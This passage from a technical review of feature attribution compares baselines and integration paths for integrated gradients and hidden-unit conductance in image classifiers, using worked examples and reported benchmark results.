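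Tan reports that this last remedy failed when the shift was cross-shaped and so differed between pixels. This is puzzling because, if the first layer compensates exactly, the shifted network has the same gradients at the shifted points, and the formula must give the same credits for a shift of any shape. Perhaps the compensation was not exact in that run.

### Noise, blur and distance

The word "uniform" has two meanings in this literature. Tan calls a baseline uniform if every pixel is the same color. Sturmfels and colleagues use the word for an image in which each pixel has a random value, with all valid values equally likely. "Uniform noise" below always means the random image.

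With uniform noise, absence means that a pixel could have had any value, regardless of its neighbors. In any single noise image, some pixels will happen to be close in value to the input's, and those pixels get little credit. This leaves random blemishes in the attribution map, which fade if we average over many draws.

Averaging still doesn't remove the effect on hidden units. Noise has many sharp contrasts between neighboring pixels, so units that detect edges and fine texture are already active at the baseline. The edge unit in the two-pixel example has an average activation of 1/6 on uniform noise. It would therefore get negative credit on a picture with a soft edge of 0.1, even though the edge is present and the output rises with the unit's activation.

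One can also make baselines by adding Gaussian noise to the picture being explained. In a linear model, every pixel's credit then averages to zero, because the noise is as often positive as negative. In a real network, the average credit depends on how the gradient varies near the picture. Sturmfels and colleagues show that this method is nearly the same as one variant of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. That variant multiplies each gradient by the whole noisy picture instead of just the noise, and it takes the gradient only at the noisy copy instead of along the line between the copy and the original.

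A blurred copy removes fine detail, and so fine detail is what gets the credit. Pixels that resemble their neighbors hardly change and get little. Inside the network, units that respond to overall color, brightness or layout start out near their final activations, as the brightness and darkness units do in the table. Suppose a classifier recognizes lemons mainly by their yellow. A blurred lemon is still yellow, so the unit that responds to yellow would get almost no credit, and the unit for the texture of the peel would rank above it. The blurred picture may also still look like a lemon to the classifier, which leaves less of the score to divide. (Blurring can also supply the path, if we sharpen the picture step by step, but that is a separate choice.)

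Sturmfels and colleagues also tried the maximum distance baseline, which gives each pixel the valid value farthest from its own, so no pixel can lose credit by happening to match the baseline. But this baseline looks like a high-contrast negative of the picture, and they object that it doesn't represent missing information at all. For the two-pixel picture it is (0, 1), an edge at full contrast in the opposite direction. A unit that detects edges in that direction would be fully active at the baseline and would get credit for switching off.

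### Two kinds of zero inside the network

As with Captum's two defaults, a "zero baseline" for a hidden layer can mean either the activations that an all-zero input produces or activations set to zero. The two often differ because of biases.

For example, let $x$ be the brightness of a picture, which is never negative, and let

$$h_1 = \max(x + 1.5,\, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(8x,\, 0), \qquad F = 3h_1 + h_2 .$$

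A black picture gives $h_1 = 1.5$ and $h_2 = 0$. No picture can bring the first unit down to zero, so this network never reaches the hidden vector (0, 0). A picture with $x = 0.5$ gives $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 4$.

| Baseline for the layer | Credit of $h_1$ | Credit of $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero, (0, 0) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Activations for the black picture, (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

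Only the baseline can have caused the ranking to flip, because with a linear readout each unit's attribution is its weight times its change in activation from the baseline to the input, whatever the path.

With the zero vector as the baseline, $h_1$ gets a credit of 6, but 4.5 of that would be there for a black picture too. A unit like this can rank near the top for every picture, even though it barely distinguishes one picture from another. Using the black picture's activations as the baseline removes that constant part.

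The meaning of the zero vector also depends on how the network is written. If we replace $h_1$ with $g_1 = h_1 - 1.5$ and add 4.5 to the output, the network still computes the same function. But the first unit's credit drops from 6 to 1.5 when the baseline is zero, while it is 1.5 in both versions when the baseline is the activations for the black picture. This is the hidden-layer version of the experiment with the shifted pixels.

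Zero can still be a reasonable baseline for a ReLU layer. Lundstrom and colleagues argue that such a layer encodes "no feature present" as zero, so they set units to zero when they prune a network. But they compute conductance from a black image, so the ranking and the test of the ranking use different baselines. In the example above, setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting $h_2$ to zero lowers it by 4, while their conductances are 1.5 and 4. Pruning would rank $h_1$ first and conductance would rank $h_2$ first, so the conductance ranking would appear wrong even though it is correct for its own baseline.

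Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, propose choosing one baseline input $x'$ for the whole model. The baseline of a hidden layer is then $h(x')$, and the baseline of the output is $F(x')$. They criticize ODAM, a method for explaining object detectors, because it multiplies gradients by activations and so implicitly uses a hidden vector of zeros as its baseline. They see no way to identify a clear and unique input that would produce that vector.

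They also reject the usual advice to pick a baseline with a near-zero score. They argue that this advice works for classifiers because the softmax pushes most class probabilities close to zero anyway. They apply their method to DETR, an object detector that outputs box corners as well as class scores. Given a black picture, DETR still produces boxes and scores, and a coordinate of zero is just the edge of the frame. Their rule doesn't require the baseline output to be near zero, because the credits explain the difference between the model's actual output and its output for the baseline.

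Fixing the baseline at the input makes layers easier to compare, because the credits in every layer add up to the same $F(x) - F(x')$, whereas zero vectors give each layer its own total. But every layer then inherits the weaknesses of the chosen input. In the two-pixel example, the darkness unit gets −0.4 when we start from a black picture and +0.6 when we start from zero activations. Here the zero activations give a better indication of whether the network uses darkness, so neither zero inputs nor zero activations are a safe choice in general.

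### Averaging over training examples

If no single picture represents absence well, we can use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call their version expected gradients. It is the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

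We draw one training example $x'$ and one random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, take the gradient at that single point on the line from $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiply it by $x_i - x'_i$. Averaging many such draws gives the estimate, so we don't have to compute a full integral for each baseline. Erion and colleagues needed a method that took this little compute because they wanted to penalize undesirable attributions during training. One draw per training example was enough, since the errors average out over training.

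Each baseline satisfies completeness on its own, so we can average both sides:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

The credits sum to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its average output over the baselines, so the total depends on which examples we use as baselines. In a two-class model with balanced data, the average probability of each class is about ½, so the credits for a confident prediction sum to only about ½.

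For hidden units, we can average conductance over baseline inputs, or average the straight-line credits over the activations that those inputs produce. Averaging the credits can give a different result from averaging the baselines first. Suppose the output is $\max(h_1 + h_2 - 1,\, 0)$, the hidden activations are (1, 1), and the hidden baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely. Along the straight line from (0, 0), each unit gets a credit of ½. Along the line from (1, 0), the first unit doesn't change, so the second gets the full credit of 1. The average credits are therefore ¼ and ¾, whereas the averaged baseline, (½, 0), gives ⅓ and ⅔.

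The mean of the two baselines is (0.5, 0). On the line from there to (1, 1), the output starts to rise a third of the way along, and from then on its slope in each unit is 1. The first unit changes by ½, so it gets ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, and the second changes by 1, so it gets ⅔. Both methods give a total of 1 and more credit to the second unit, but the second unit gets twice as much as the first here and three times as much with the other method.

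With a linear readout, this disagreement disappears. A unit with weight $w_j$ gets $w_j\big(h_j - \mathbb{E}[h'_j]\big)$, so only its mean activation over the baselines matters, and we can skip the sampling. That mean usually differs from the unit's activation on the mean picture. In the two-pixel example, the pictures (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give the edge unit activations of 0.8 and 0, with a mean of 0.4, but their mean picture is plain gray and gives an activation of 0.

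A baseline averaged over the training data gives little credit to typical values. In the table, the edge unit gets no credit because the picture's edge is as strong as the average edge in the data. The same happens to inputs when the baseline is the mean input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection whose state loops around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables get little credit near the center, presumably because states there are close to the mean.

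Lundstrom and colleagues worked out how the usual axioms change when the baseline is a distribution. Sensitivity now uses the average output over the baselines instead of the output at a single baseline. The rule against negative credit applies only if no step from any of the baselines toward the input lowers the output. The symmetry axiom requires the two features' baseline values to be exchangeable rather than equal, so swapping them must leave the distribution unchanged.

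The two units play the same role in the output and both equal 1 at the end of the path, so by the symmetry condition a single baseline with equal values would give them equal credit. They get ¼ and ¾ in the example above because the first unit is sometimes on at the baseline and the second never is. A difference in rank between two units can therefore come entirely from how often they are active in the reference data.

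The estimates are also noisy. In the same example, each draw contributes either 0 or 1 to each unit, so the standard error is about 0.04 after 100 draws and about 0.02 after 500. These errors are small enough to separate ¼ from ¾, but in a layer of thousands of units, many units adjacent in the ranking will differ by less than the error. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients were further from satisfying completeness than integrated gradients with one baseline.

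They also ask whether averaging only postpones the problem, since we must now choose a distribution instead of a single baseline image. Training images at least preserve the correlations between neighboring pixels, which independent noise destroys. Sarpong and Commey warn that a straight path from an all-zero input starts among inputs unlike any in the data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Paths from training images can also pass through unnatural inputs, such as an equal blend of a zebra and a teapot.

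### Baselines with a neutral prediction

Tan takes a different approach, which is to let the model define absence. A baseline is uninformative, on this view, if the model has no idea what it is looking at. Tan measures this with the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c ,$$

which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum entropy baseline is the input that maximizes $H$. We find it by gradient ascent, once per model, and use it for every picture. A cheaper version searches only among constant colors.

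To test whether such baselines assign credit more accurately, Tan built small tables of data in which only some features determined the label. Networks trained on them reached 100 percent accuracy, so the right answer was known. The baseline values that best recovered the relevant features were close to those with the highest entropy. MNIST digits have no right answer to compare against, so Tan measured agreement with a weighted vote of 17 other explanation settings, which is weaker evidence. The best baselines were again near the entropy peak for two networks, and for two others they moved toward it without matching it.

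*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) takes up the idea but doesn't look for one baseline in advance. It first plans a route for the prediction, from the model's actual class probabilities to equal probabilities for all classes. Taking the square root of each probability turns every prediction into a point on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc between the start and end points. Starting from the original picture, the method then makes small changes so that the model's predictions roughly follow the arc, with limits on how far the prediction and the picture may move in one step. Finally, it adds up the gradients of the class's raw score along the resulting path of pictures.

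Completeness holds relative to the image where the process ends, whether or not the prediction there is neutral. In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, the method's clearest gain was on Magnitude Aligned Scoring. On the more common tests that delete or restore pixels, it was competitive with other methods but not clearly better.

Some baselines depend on the picture being explained. Tan considers it an advantage that the maximum entropy baseline does not, because a baseline made from the picture may retain some of its content.

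A more basic difficulty for hidden units is that a neutral prediction doesn't determine the activations behind it. Take the readout $3h_1 + h_2$ for one class, again with activations of 2 and 4, but suppose that $h_1$ can now fall below 1.5. If a second class has a fixed raw score of 4.5, the prediction is neutral wherever $3h_1 + h_2 = 4.5$. The baselines (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 3) both meet this condition, but the first gives the units attributions of 1.5 and 4, while the second gives them 4.5 and 1. Both baselines are perfectly uninformative by the entropy measure, yet they rank the two units in opposite orders.

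### Baselines sampled along the path

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep a single starting baseline $x'$ but also use the points between it and the input as baselines. They pick a random fraction $s$, start at $x' + s(x - x')$, compute integrated gradients from there, and average over $s$. This turns out to need no sampling. The gradient at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way counts only for those baselines that lie before it, so the average is

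$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that $s \le \alpha$. If all values of $s$ are equally likely, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$. This is ordinary integrated gradients with more weight on the gradients near the input, and it costs the same to compute.

Ordinary completeness fails because the credits add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the sampled baselines. For a saturated network, this difference may be very small. In the saturated example from the first section, the output rises to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays flat. The average output along the path is therefore 0.75, and the input gets a credit of 0.25 instead of 1.

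The weighting can also rank one unit above another when both contribute equally. Let the output be $\min(2h_1,\, 1) + \max(2h_2 - 1,\, 0)$, with both units going from 0 to 1 together. Each unit raises the output by 1, the first during the first half of the path and the second during the second half. Integrated gradients gives each a credit of 1, but the path-sampled version gives them ¼ and ¾ because it systematically favors units whose effect comes late in the path.

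In return, uniform sampling makes the credits more stable. If the gradients along the path contain random noise, it cuts the variance of each credit to a third. Kamalov and colleagues prove this and confirm it on three small functions of three variables, adding artificial noise to the gradients.

But the credits shrink as well. One of the three functions is the sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and for any linear function each credit falls to half its former size. The variance falls to a third, which leaves the standard deviation at 58 percent of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15 percent relative to the credits. Halving the ordinary credits would have cut the variance further, to a quarter. For a linear function, at least, the smaller variance does not make the ranking more reliable.

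### How the baselines did in tests on pixels

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They ranked each photograph's pixels by credit, replaced the top-ranked ones with either a mean value or a blurred version, and measured how fast the score of the correct class fell. The training-data and uniform-noise baselines beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring. In a second test, they covered a box around the center of mass of the credits. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random credits, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

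The blurred baseline's success suggests that such a test partly measures whether the baseline matches the replacement, which matters for later results too. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores pixel rankings by how quickly restoring the top pixels recovers the class score, minus how well the class score holds up when those pixels are deleted. On ImageNet, changing only the baseline nearly doubled the result for ordinary integrated gradients, from 0.156 with a zero baseline to 0.304 with a blurred copy. A mean image scored 0.272.

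Tan's comparison has the problem in a stronger form, because the test replaces pixels with values from the maximum entropy baseline and measures success by entropy. A fully connected digit classifier gave these average scores over 10,000 test digits:

| Baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, any picture | 0.321 |
| Maximum entropy, constant color | 0.277 |
| Blurred copy | 0.274 |
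| Mean of the training data | 0.274 |
| Zero | 0.272 |
| Black | 0.250 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 |
| White | 0.188 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 |
| Random credits, for comparison | 0.010 |

On a convolutional network for the same digits, the unrestricted maximum entropy baseline lost its lead. It scored 0.511, behind the blurred image at 0.517 and zero at 0.531, even though the test was designed around it. The maximum distance baseline scored lowest of the baselines on both networks, with 0.382 on the convolutional one. This supports the criticism that it retains too much of the input image.

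Erion and colleagues used synthetic data with correlated features rather than photographs. Expected gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, too many to attribute to chance, but the margins were small (for example, 3.731 against 3.667).

Looking at the attribution maps can't settle which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with altered images of digits in which the brightness of the top left corner reveals the label. The network learned to rely on the corner, and expected gradients correctly highlighted it. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, traced the shape of the digit and looked far more convincing. Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best baseline.

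These comparisons all rank pixels or other inputs, not hidden units. A baseline that does well on pixels may not do well one layer further in, where a single bias can reverse the ranking.

### Absence of information, or a question

One of the two main views in this work is that a baseline should carry no information, so that the credits reflect the input and not the baseline. The maximum distance baseline shows why. If a baseline has outlines and contrasts of its own, units get credit for removing them.

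A baseline should be uninformative, but it is hard to say for whom. Tan distinguishes baselines that are uninformative to people, such as a black picture, relative to the data, such as the average of the training set, or to the model. These criteria lead to different baselines. For example, a classifier that sorts black pictures from white ones would be completely certain about a black baseline. Tan chooses the last criterion, but as the two neutral points above showed, it still doesn't determine the ranking of hidden units.

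On the second view, the baseline determines which question the attribution answers, so different baselines can give different correct attributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* counts an explicit baseline as an advantage for this reason. Cui and Fan allow any input as a baseline, as long as we read the result as an explanation of the difference from that baseline. Sarpong and Commey list baselines chosen because the model's output for them is meaningful, such as an example of another class. Martino and Tschiatschek start from the idea of "no evidence," but note that their method could instead aim for a tie between two chosen classes.

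Suppose we want to know which units make a network classify a photograph as a zebra. If the baseline is a black picture, units for legs, hooves, manes and stripes may all get credit. If the baseline is a photograph of a horse, the units for legs and hooves lose their credit because they are active in both pictures, while the units for stripes keep theirs. Both lists are correct, but the first explains why the network detects a zebra rather than nothing, and the second why it detects a zebra rather than a horse.

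For hidden units, the second view seems more workable because it doesn't require a single correct state of no information, which nobody has defined for a hidden layer. Some baselines are still poor choices under this view. The geoscience study warns that a mean state may never occur in the data, especially when there are many variables, and a comparison with an impossible state is hard to interpret. A real photograph of a horse avoids that problem, but it differs from the zebra photograph in background, pose and light as well as stripes, so units for dry grass will get credit along with the units for stripes. To isolate the effect of the stripes, we would need the same photograph with only the stripes removed. People attempt this when they build baselines that remove a single concept.

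## Choosing a curved path through image space: blurred and guided paths

After choosing a baseline, we also have to choose a path from it to the actual image. The order in which hidden units change along that path can determine which of them gets the credit. Suppose both activations in the two-unit network with output $\max(h_1 + h_2 - 1,\, 0)$ go from 0 to 1. If $h_1$ rises first, the output stays at 0 until $h_2$ starts to rise, so $h_2$ gets the full credit of 1. In the reverse order, $h_1$ gets all the credit, and along the straight line each unit gets ½.

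The last unit to change gets the credit here because the output needs both units. If either unit is enough, as in $\min(h_1 + h_2,\, 1)$, the first one to change gets it.

We could avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them, as Shapley and Shubik did in work on cost sharing, but the result can still differ from the straight line's. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets all the credit, but averaging the two orders gives each variable half. They say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. Averaging over all orders is impractical for images, since a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 factorial orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

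Sarpong and Commey don't regard such disagreements as errors, because there is no unique way to split the total without further assumptions. People who work with images have mostly looked for a single path whose intermediate images or gradients cause fewer problems than those on the straight line.

### From blurred to sharp

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from the observation that single pixels carry almost no information by themselves. The information is in edges, textures and shapes, which have a size as well as a position. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, therefore follows a path of ever less blurred copies of the picture:

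$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F\big(L(\alpha)\big)}{\partial L_i}\,\frac{\partial L_i(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $L(\alpha)$ is the picture after a Gaussian blur of strength $\alpha$, and $L_i(\alpha)$ is the value of its $i$-th pixel. To compute the credits, we start with a blur strong enough to remove all recognizable content and make a series of increasingly sharp copies, ending with the sharp picture. At each copy, we multiply the gradient at every pixel by the pixel's change and add up the products.

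The blur path restores large patterns first. A straight line from a blurred baseline is instead a cross-fade, so even its first step contains a faint copy of the finest detail. A Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of a wave pattern with frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\alpha\omega^2/4}$. If a fine pattern has twice the frequency of a coarse one, the fraction of its contrast that survives is the coarse pattern's fraction raised to the fourth power. When the coarse pattern has regained half its contrast, the fine one has regained only a sixteenth. Halfway along a straight line from a fully blurred copy, both would have regained half.

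A pixel's brightness need not change monotonically along the blur path. Suppose the coarse pattern adds 0.2 to a pixel's brightness and the fine pattern subtracts 0.2. The pixel has the same value in the fully blurred copy and in the sharp picture, but in between it rises by about 0.09 and then falls back. It can get credit along this path, while a straight line between the same two pictures would give it none.

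Xu and colleagues prefer blurring because it removes structure without adding any. As the blur gets stronger, no local maximum becomes brighter and no local minimum becomes darker. They cite a theorem that only the Gaussian has this property among filters that treat all directions and scales alike. A noise baseline adds bright and dark spots that aren't in the photograph, which they blame for false highlights in the explanation of a starfish picture.

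They also say the method needs no baseline, but it would be more accurate to say that it comes with its own. We still have to stop at some largest blur, and the credits add up to the score for the sharp picture minus the score for that blurred copy.

One advantage of the blurred path is that it shows at which level of blur the credit accumulates. For a classifier's label "steel arch bridge," most of the credit came while the blur width fell from 6 to 3. For "Maltese dog," most came between 3 and 0, although dogs and bridges fill about the same share of the picture in this dataset. Telling one breed of dog from another probably requires fine detail.

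Xu and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate pictures on the blur path are more natural than those of ordinary integrated gradients. For 5,000 pictures from 100 classes, they recorded the last wrong label the classifier gave before it reached the right one, and measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts. The average distance was slightly smaller on the blur path (8.59 steps) than on straight lines from noise (9.17 steps). For lemons, the most frequent wrong label on the blur path was "ping-pong ball."

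The blur path was also only modestly better at locating objects. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with hand-drawn boxes, it scored 0.738 on ImageNet, compared with 0.710 for a straight line from black and 0.729 for the average of black and white baselines. XRAI, which pools credit over image segments, scored 0.836.

### Moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first

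Ordinary integrated gradients often puts speckles of credit on the background. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace some of this noise to the straight path. They found that the gradient along the line was about ten times as large as the slope of the score in the direction of the line. Most of the gradient therefore reflects changes that have little to do with the rise in the score. The credit from this part of the gradient cancels when summed over all pixels, but it remains on individual pixels. A single pixel's errors often don't cancel along the path either, because gradients at different points on the line resemble each other.

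Guided Integrated Gradients avoids steep directions for as long as it can. The pseudocode in the appendix of *Guided Integrated Gradients* works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline, and measure the remaining distance to the picture as the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score, and set aside the pixels that already have their final values.
3. Pick the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, for example the lowest 10 percent.
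4. Move only these pixels toward their final values until the remaining distance has shrunk by $1/T$ of the original, where $T$ is the number of steps. If they arrive too soon, pick the next group using the same gradients.
5. Credit each pixel with its gradient times the distance it moved, then return to step 2.

Ideally, the path would minimize the total absolute credit over all pixels. Finding that path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so the algorithm makes the best local choice at each step. It takes about as many gradient computations as the ordinary method, but it can't compute them in parallel for a single image, because each step depends on the previous one.

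No pixel reverses direction, so the path is monotone. Completeness also holds. The method treats interchangeable pixels equally: if two such pixels have the same value, they have the same gradient, so the algorithm picks both or neither. A guided path therefore preserves symmetry for the function used to construct it, while the straight line does so for every function.

Guided paths can move far from the straight line and pass through images unlike any in the training data. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues sometimes divide the line into segments and run the algorithm on each, which forces the path through "anchors" on the line. The table gives their scores for how well each method's results agree with regions that people marked, using a black baseline for methods that need one.

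| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur path | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided path, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided path, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Edge detector that ignores the network | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |

The guided path without anchors did best of these on ordinary photographs. On retina scans, where the network detects signs of diabetic eye disease, it did worse than the edge detector, but adding anchors made it better than the straight-line path. So how tightly the path should be constrained depends on the kind of image.

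Agreement with human outlines is also an imperfect test, because a network may use the background. A second test reveals only the regions with the most credit and measures how quickly the class score recovers. On Open Images, the guided path without anchors scored 0.634 on this test, below the straight line's 0.694, while 40 anchors raised it to 0.734. (These figures average black and white baselines.)

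A third test used loops that start and end at the same picture and pass through two random points. Every loop has a reverse that cancels its credits, so the average over all loops is zero for each pixel, and Kapishnikov and colleagues take zero as the right answer. Across 10,000 loops, the guided method's squared error was between a fifth and slightly over a quarter of the straight-line method's, depending on the network. This suggests that the guided method's credits depend less on the route through other pictures, though zero is the right answer only by definition.

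### Carrying the paths over to hidden units

Dhamdhere and colleagues defined conductance on the straight line between two inputs, but Lundstrom and colleagues note that it can also be defined on other paths. To use one in the step-by-step version from Shrikumar and colleagues, we only have to replace the series of faded pictures with blurred or guided ones. The consequences below are inferences from that formula, not experimental results.

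The path still makes no difference if the rest of the network is linear. So a curved path cannot change the ranking of units in a last hidden layer that feeds directly into the raw class scores, unless it also changes the baseline.

In earlier layers, a blur path can give different credit to units that respond to coarse patterns and units that respond to fine ones. Let $h_1$ measure the strength of the coarse pattern from the earlier example, and $h_2$ the strength of the pattern with twice the frequency. Both are 0 in the fully blurred copy and 1 in the sharp picture, and along the blur path $h_2 = h_1^4$. If the output requires both units, as in $\max(h_1 + h_2 - 1,\, 0)$, it starts to rise when $h_1$ is about 0.72 and $h_2$ about 0.28. From there to the sharp picture, $h_1$ rises by 0.28 and $h_2$ by 0.72, and these increases are their credits. The straight line between the same two pictures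 gives each unit a credit of ½.

If either unit is enough, the output levels off at that same point and the credits reverse, with 0.72 going to the coarse unit and 0.28 to the fine one. A blur path therefore gives more credit to whichever units, coarse or fine, are changing at the level of blur where the score responds. For the bridge, those would probably be units for large shapes, and for the Maltese, units for fine texture.

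Guided paths raise a different problem, because their route depends on the output we are explaining. Suppose two hidden units each pass on the value of one pixel, and both go from 0 to 1. The scores of two classes are

$$A = 2h_1 + h_1h_2, \qquad B = 2h_2 + h_1h_2 .$$

For class $A$, the slopes at the start are 2 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. The algorithm moves the second pixel all the way, and that pixel gets no credit. It then moves the first pixel, whose slope is now 3. For class $B$, it does the opposite.

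| Output | Guided path: $h_1$ | Guided path: $h_2$ | Straight line: $h_1$ | Straight line: $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| $B$ | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| $A - B$ | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Both classes contain the same product, $h_1h_2$. The straight line always splits the credit for this product equally, but the guided path gives it all to $h_1$ in one class and all to $h_2$ in the other. Subtracting the guided scores for $B$ from those for $A$ gives 3 and −3, while explaining the difference $A - B$ directly gives 2 and −2, so linearity fails. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity for further study, and this example shows that their path rule is not additive.

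We can't attribute the whole difference between a unit's guided scores for "zebra" and "horse" to the unit's role in the two classes, because some of it may come from the difference between the two paths. We could avoid this by building the path for one class and integrating the scores of both along it, but the path would then suit only that class.

The partly restored pictures on a guided path can also activate units that are inactive at both ends. Suppose two neighboring pixels both go from 0 to 0.8, and a unit responds to the edge between them, $\max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0)$. Neither the baseline nor the final picture has an edge there, and on the straight line the pixels stay equal, so the unit stays at 0. If the guided path moves the first pixel before the second, the unit rises to 0.8 and falls back to 0. It gets net credit if the output's sensitivity to it differs between the rise and the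 fall.

Small pixel gradients also do not guarantee small unit credits. A pixel's gradient may be near zero because the pixel drives two units whose effects on the output cancel. The algorithm would move that pixel early because its gradient is small, yet one unit would get a large positive credit and the other a large negative one.

### Spectral, manifold and Fisher–Rao paths

Kim and colleagues also go from coarse to fine, but without blurring. They take the difference between the picture and the baseline as a matrix, for each color channel, and use singular value decomposition to split it into simple layers, ranked by how much of the difference each accounts for. Their spectral path brings in the largest layers first. If $\sigma_i$ is the size of the $i$-th layer, that layer fades in between the fractions

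$$s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad s_i + \omega$$

of the path. The parameter $\omega$ controls the overlap. At $\omega = 1$ all the layers come in together, which gives the straight line, and Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

For a picture of four pixels and a black baseline, the difference might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

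The sizes of the two layers are 1.2 and 0.4. With $\omega = 0.4$, the path adds the even brightness over its first 40 percent and the diagonal contrast over the next 40 percent. Two of the pixels overshoot to 0.6 and return to 0.4, so this path isn't monotone either. A unit for brightness would finish changing before a unit for the contrast started. If the output required both, as in the order example, the contrast unit would get all the credit.

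*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) follows shortest curves in the internal space of a generative model that has learned what realistic pictures look like, so that the pictures along the path stay realistic. This is meant to reduce noise and make credits harder to manipulate with small, deliberate changes to the picture. If the generative model is good enough, hidden units should also have more typical activations along the path.

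Kim and colleagues compared these paths on ImageNet, using the score for restoring the top pixels minus the score for deleting them. A higher difference is better.

| Path | Starts from | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold | Black | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided | Black | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | Blurred copy | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
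| Spectral | Black | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Four of the paths start from a black image, so the differences in their scores come from the path. The spectral path roughly doubles the straight line's score on two of the networks, and the manifold path barely changes it. The blur path starts from a different baseline, which may explain part of its advantage over the straight line.

The spectral path did not always perform best. On pet photographs with ResNet18, it scored 0.521, while the blur path scored 0.546. In a pilot study on text, the spectral path came close to ordinary integrated gradients only when the overlap was large enough to make the path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues also stress that their optimality result is about how well the partial pictures reconstruct the difference. It doesn't prove that the credits are more faithful to the network.

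The Fisher–Rao path of Martino and Tschiatschek leads toward a prediction of equal probabilities. Its end image depends on the steps taken, so its results do not isolate the effect of the path. Magnitude Aligned Scoring tests whether the amount of credit, and not just its ranking, matches changes in the model's confidence. On the insertion version of this test, the Fisher–Rao path beat all ten competitors on five of six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for the straight line and 0.577 for the blur path.

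The blur path led 0.563 to 0.492 in the ordinary insertion test, which depends only on the ranking. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this test favors the blur path because the test removes pixels by blurring them. Each method thus leads on a different measure, and the insertion test seems more relevant for ranking units.

Whether we can compare one unit's scores across classes depends on what determines the path:

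| Path | What determines it | Same path for every class? | Can a pixel reverse direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Baseline and picture | Yes | No |
| Blur | Picture | Yes | Yes |
| Guided | Baseline, picture and gradients of the chosen score | No | No |
| Spectral | Baseline and picture | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold | Baseline, picture and generative model | Yes | Yes |
| Fisher–Rao | Picture and predicted probabilities of all classes | Yes | Yes |

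Martino and Tschiatschek also offer a faster version that groups all the other classes together. But its path depends on the chosen class, so it has the same problem as the guided path.

### Evidence from inside networks

No one appears to have directly tested these curved paths on rankings of single hidden units. All the experiments above score inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked and pruned units, but used the straight line from a black picture. A clean test would change only the path and keep the baseline, picture and output fixed. For the blur path, this means comparing it with a straight line from the same fully blurred copy.

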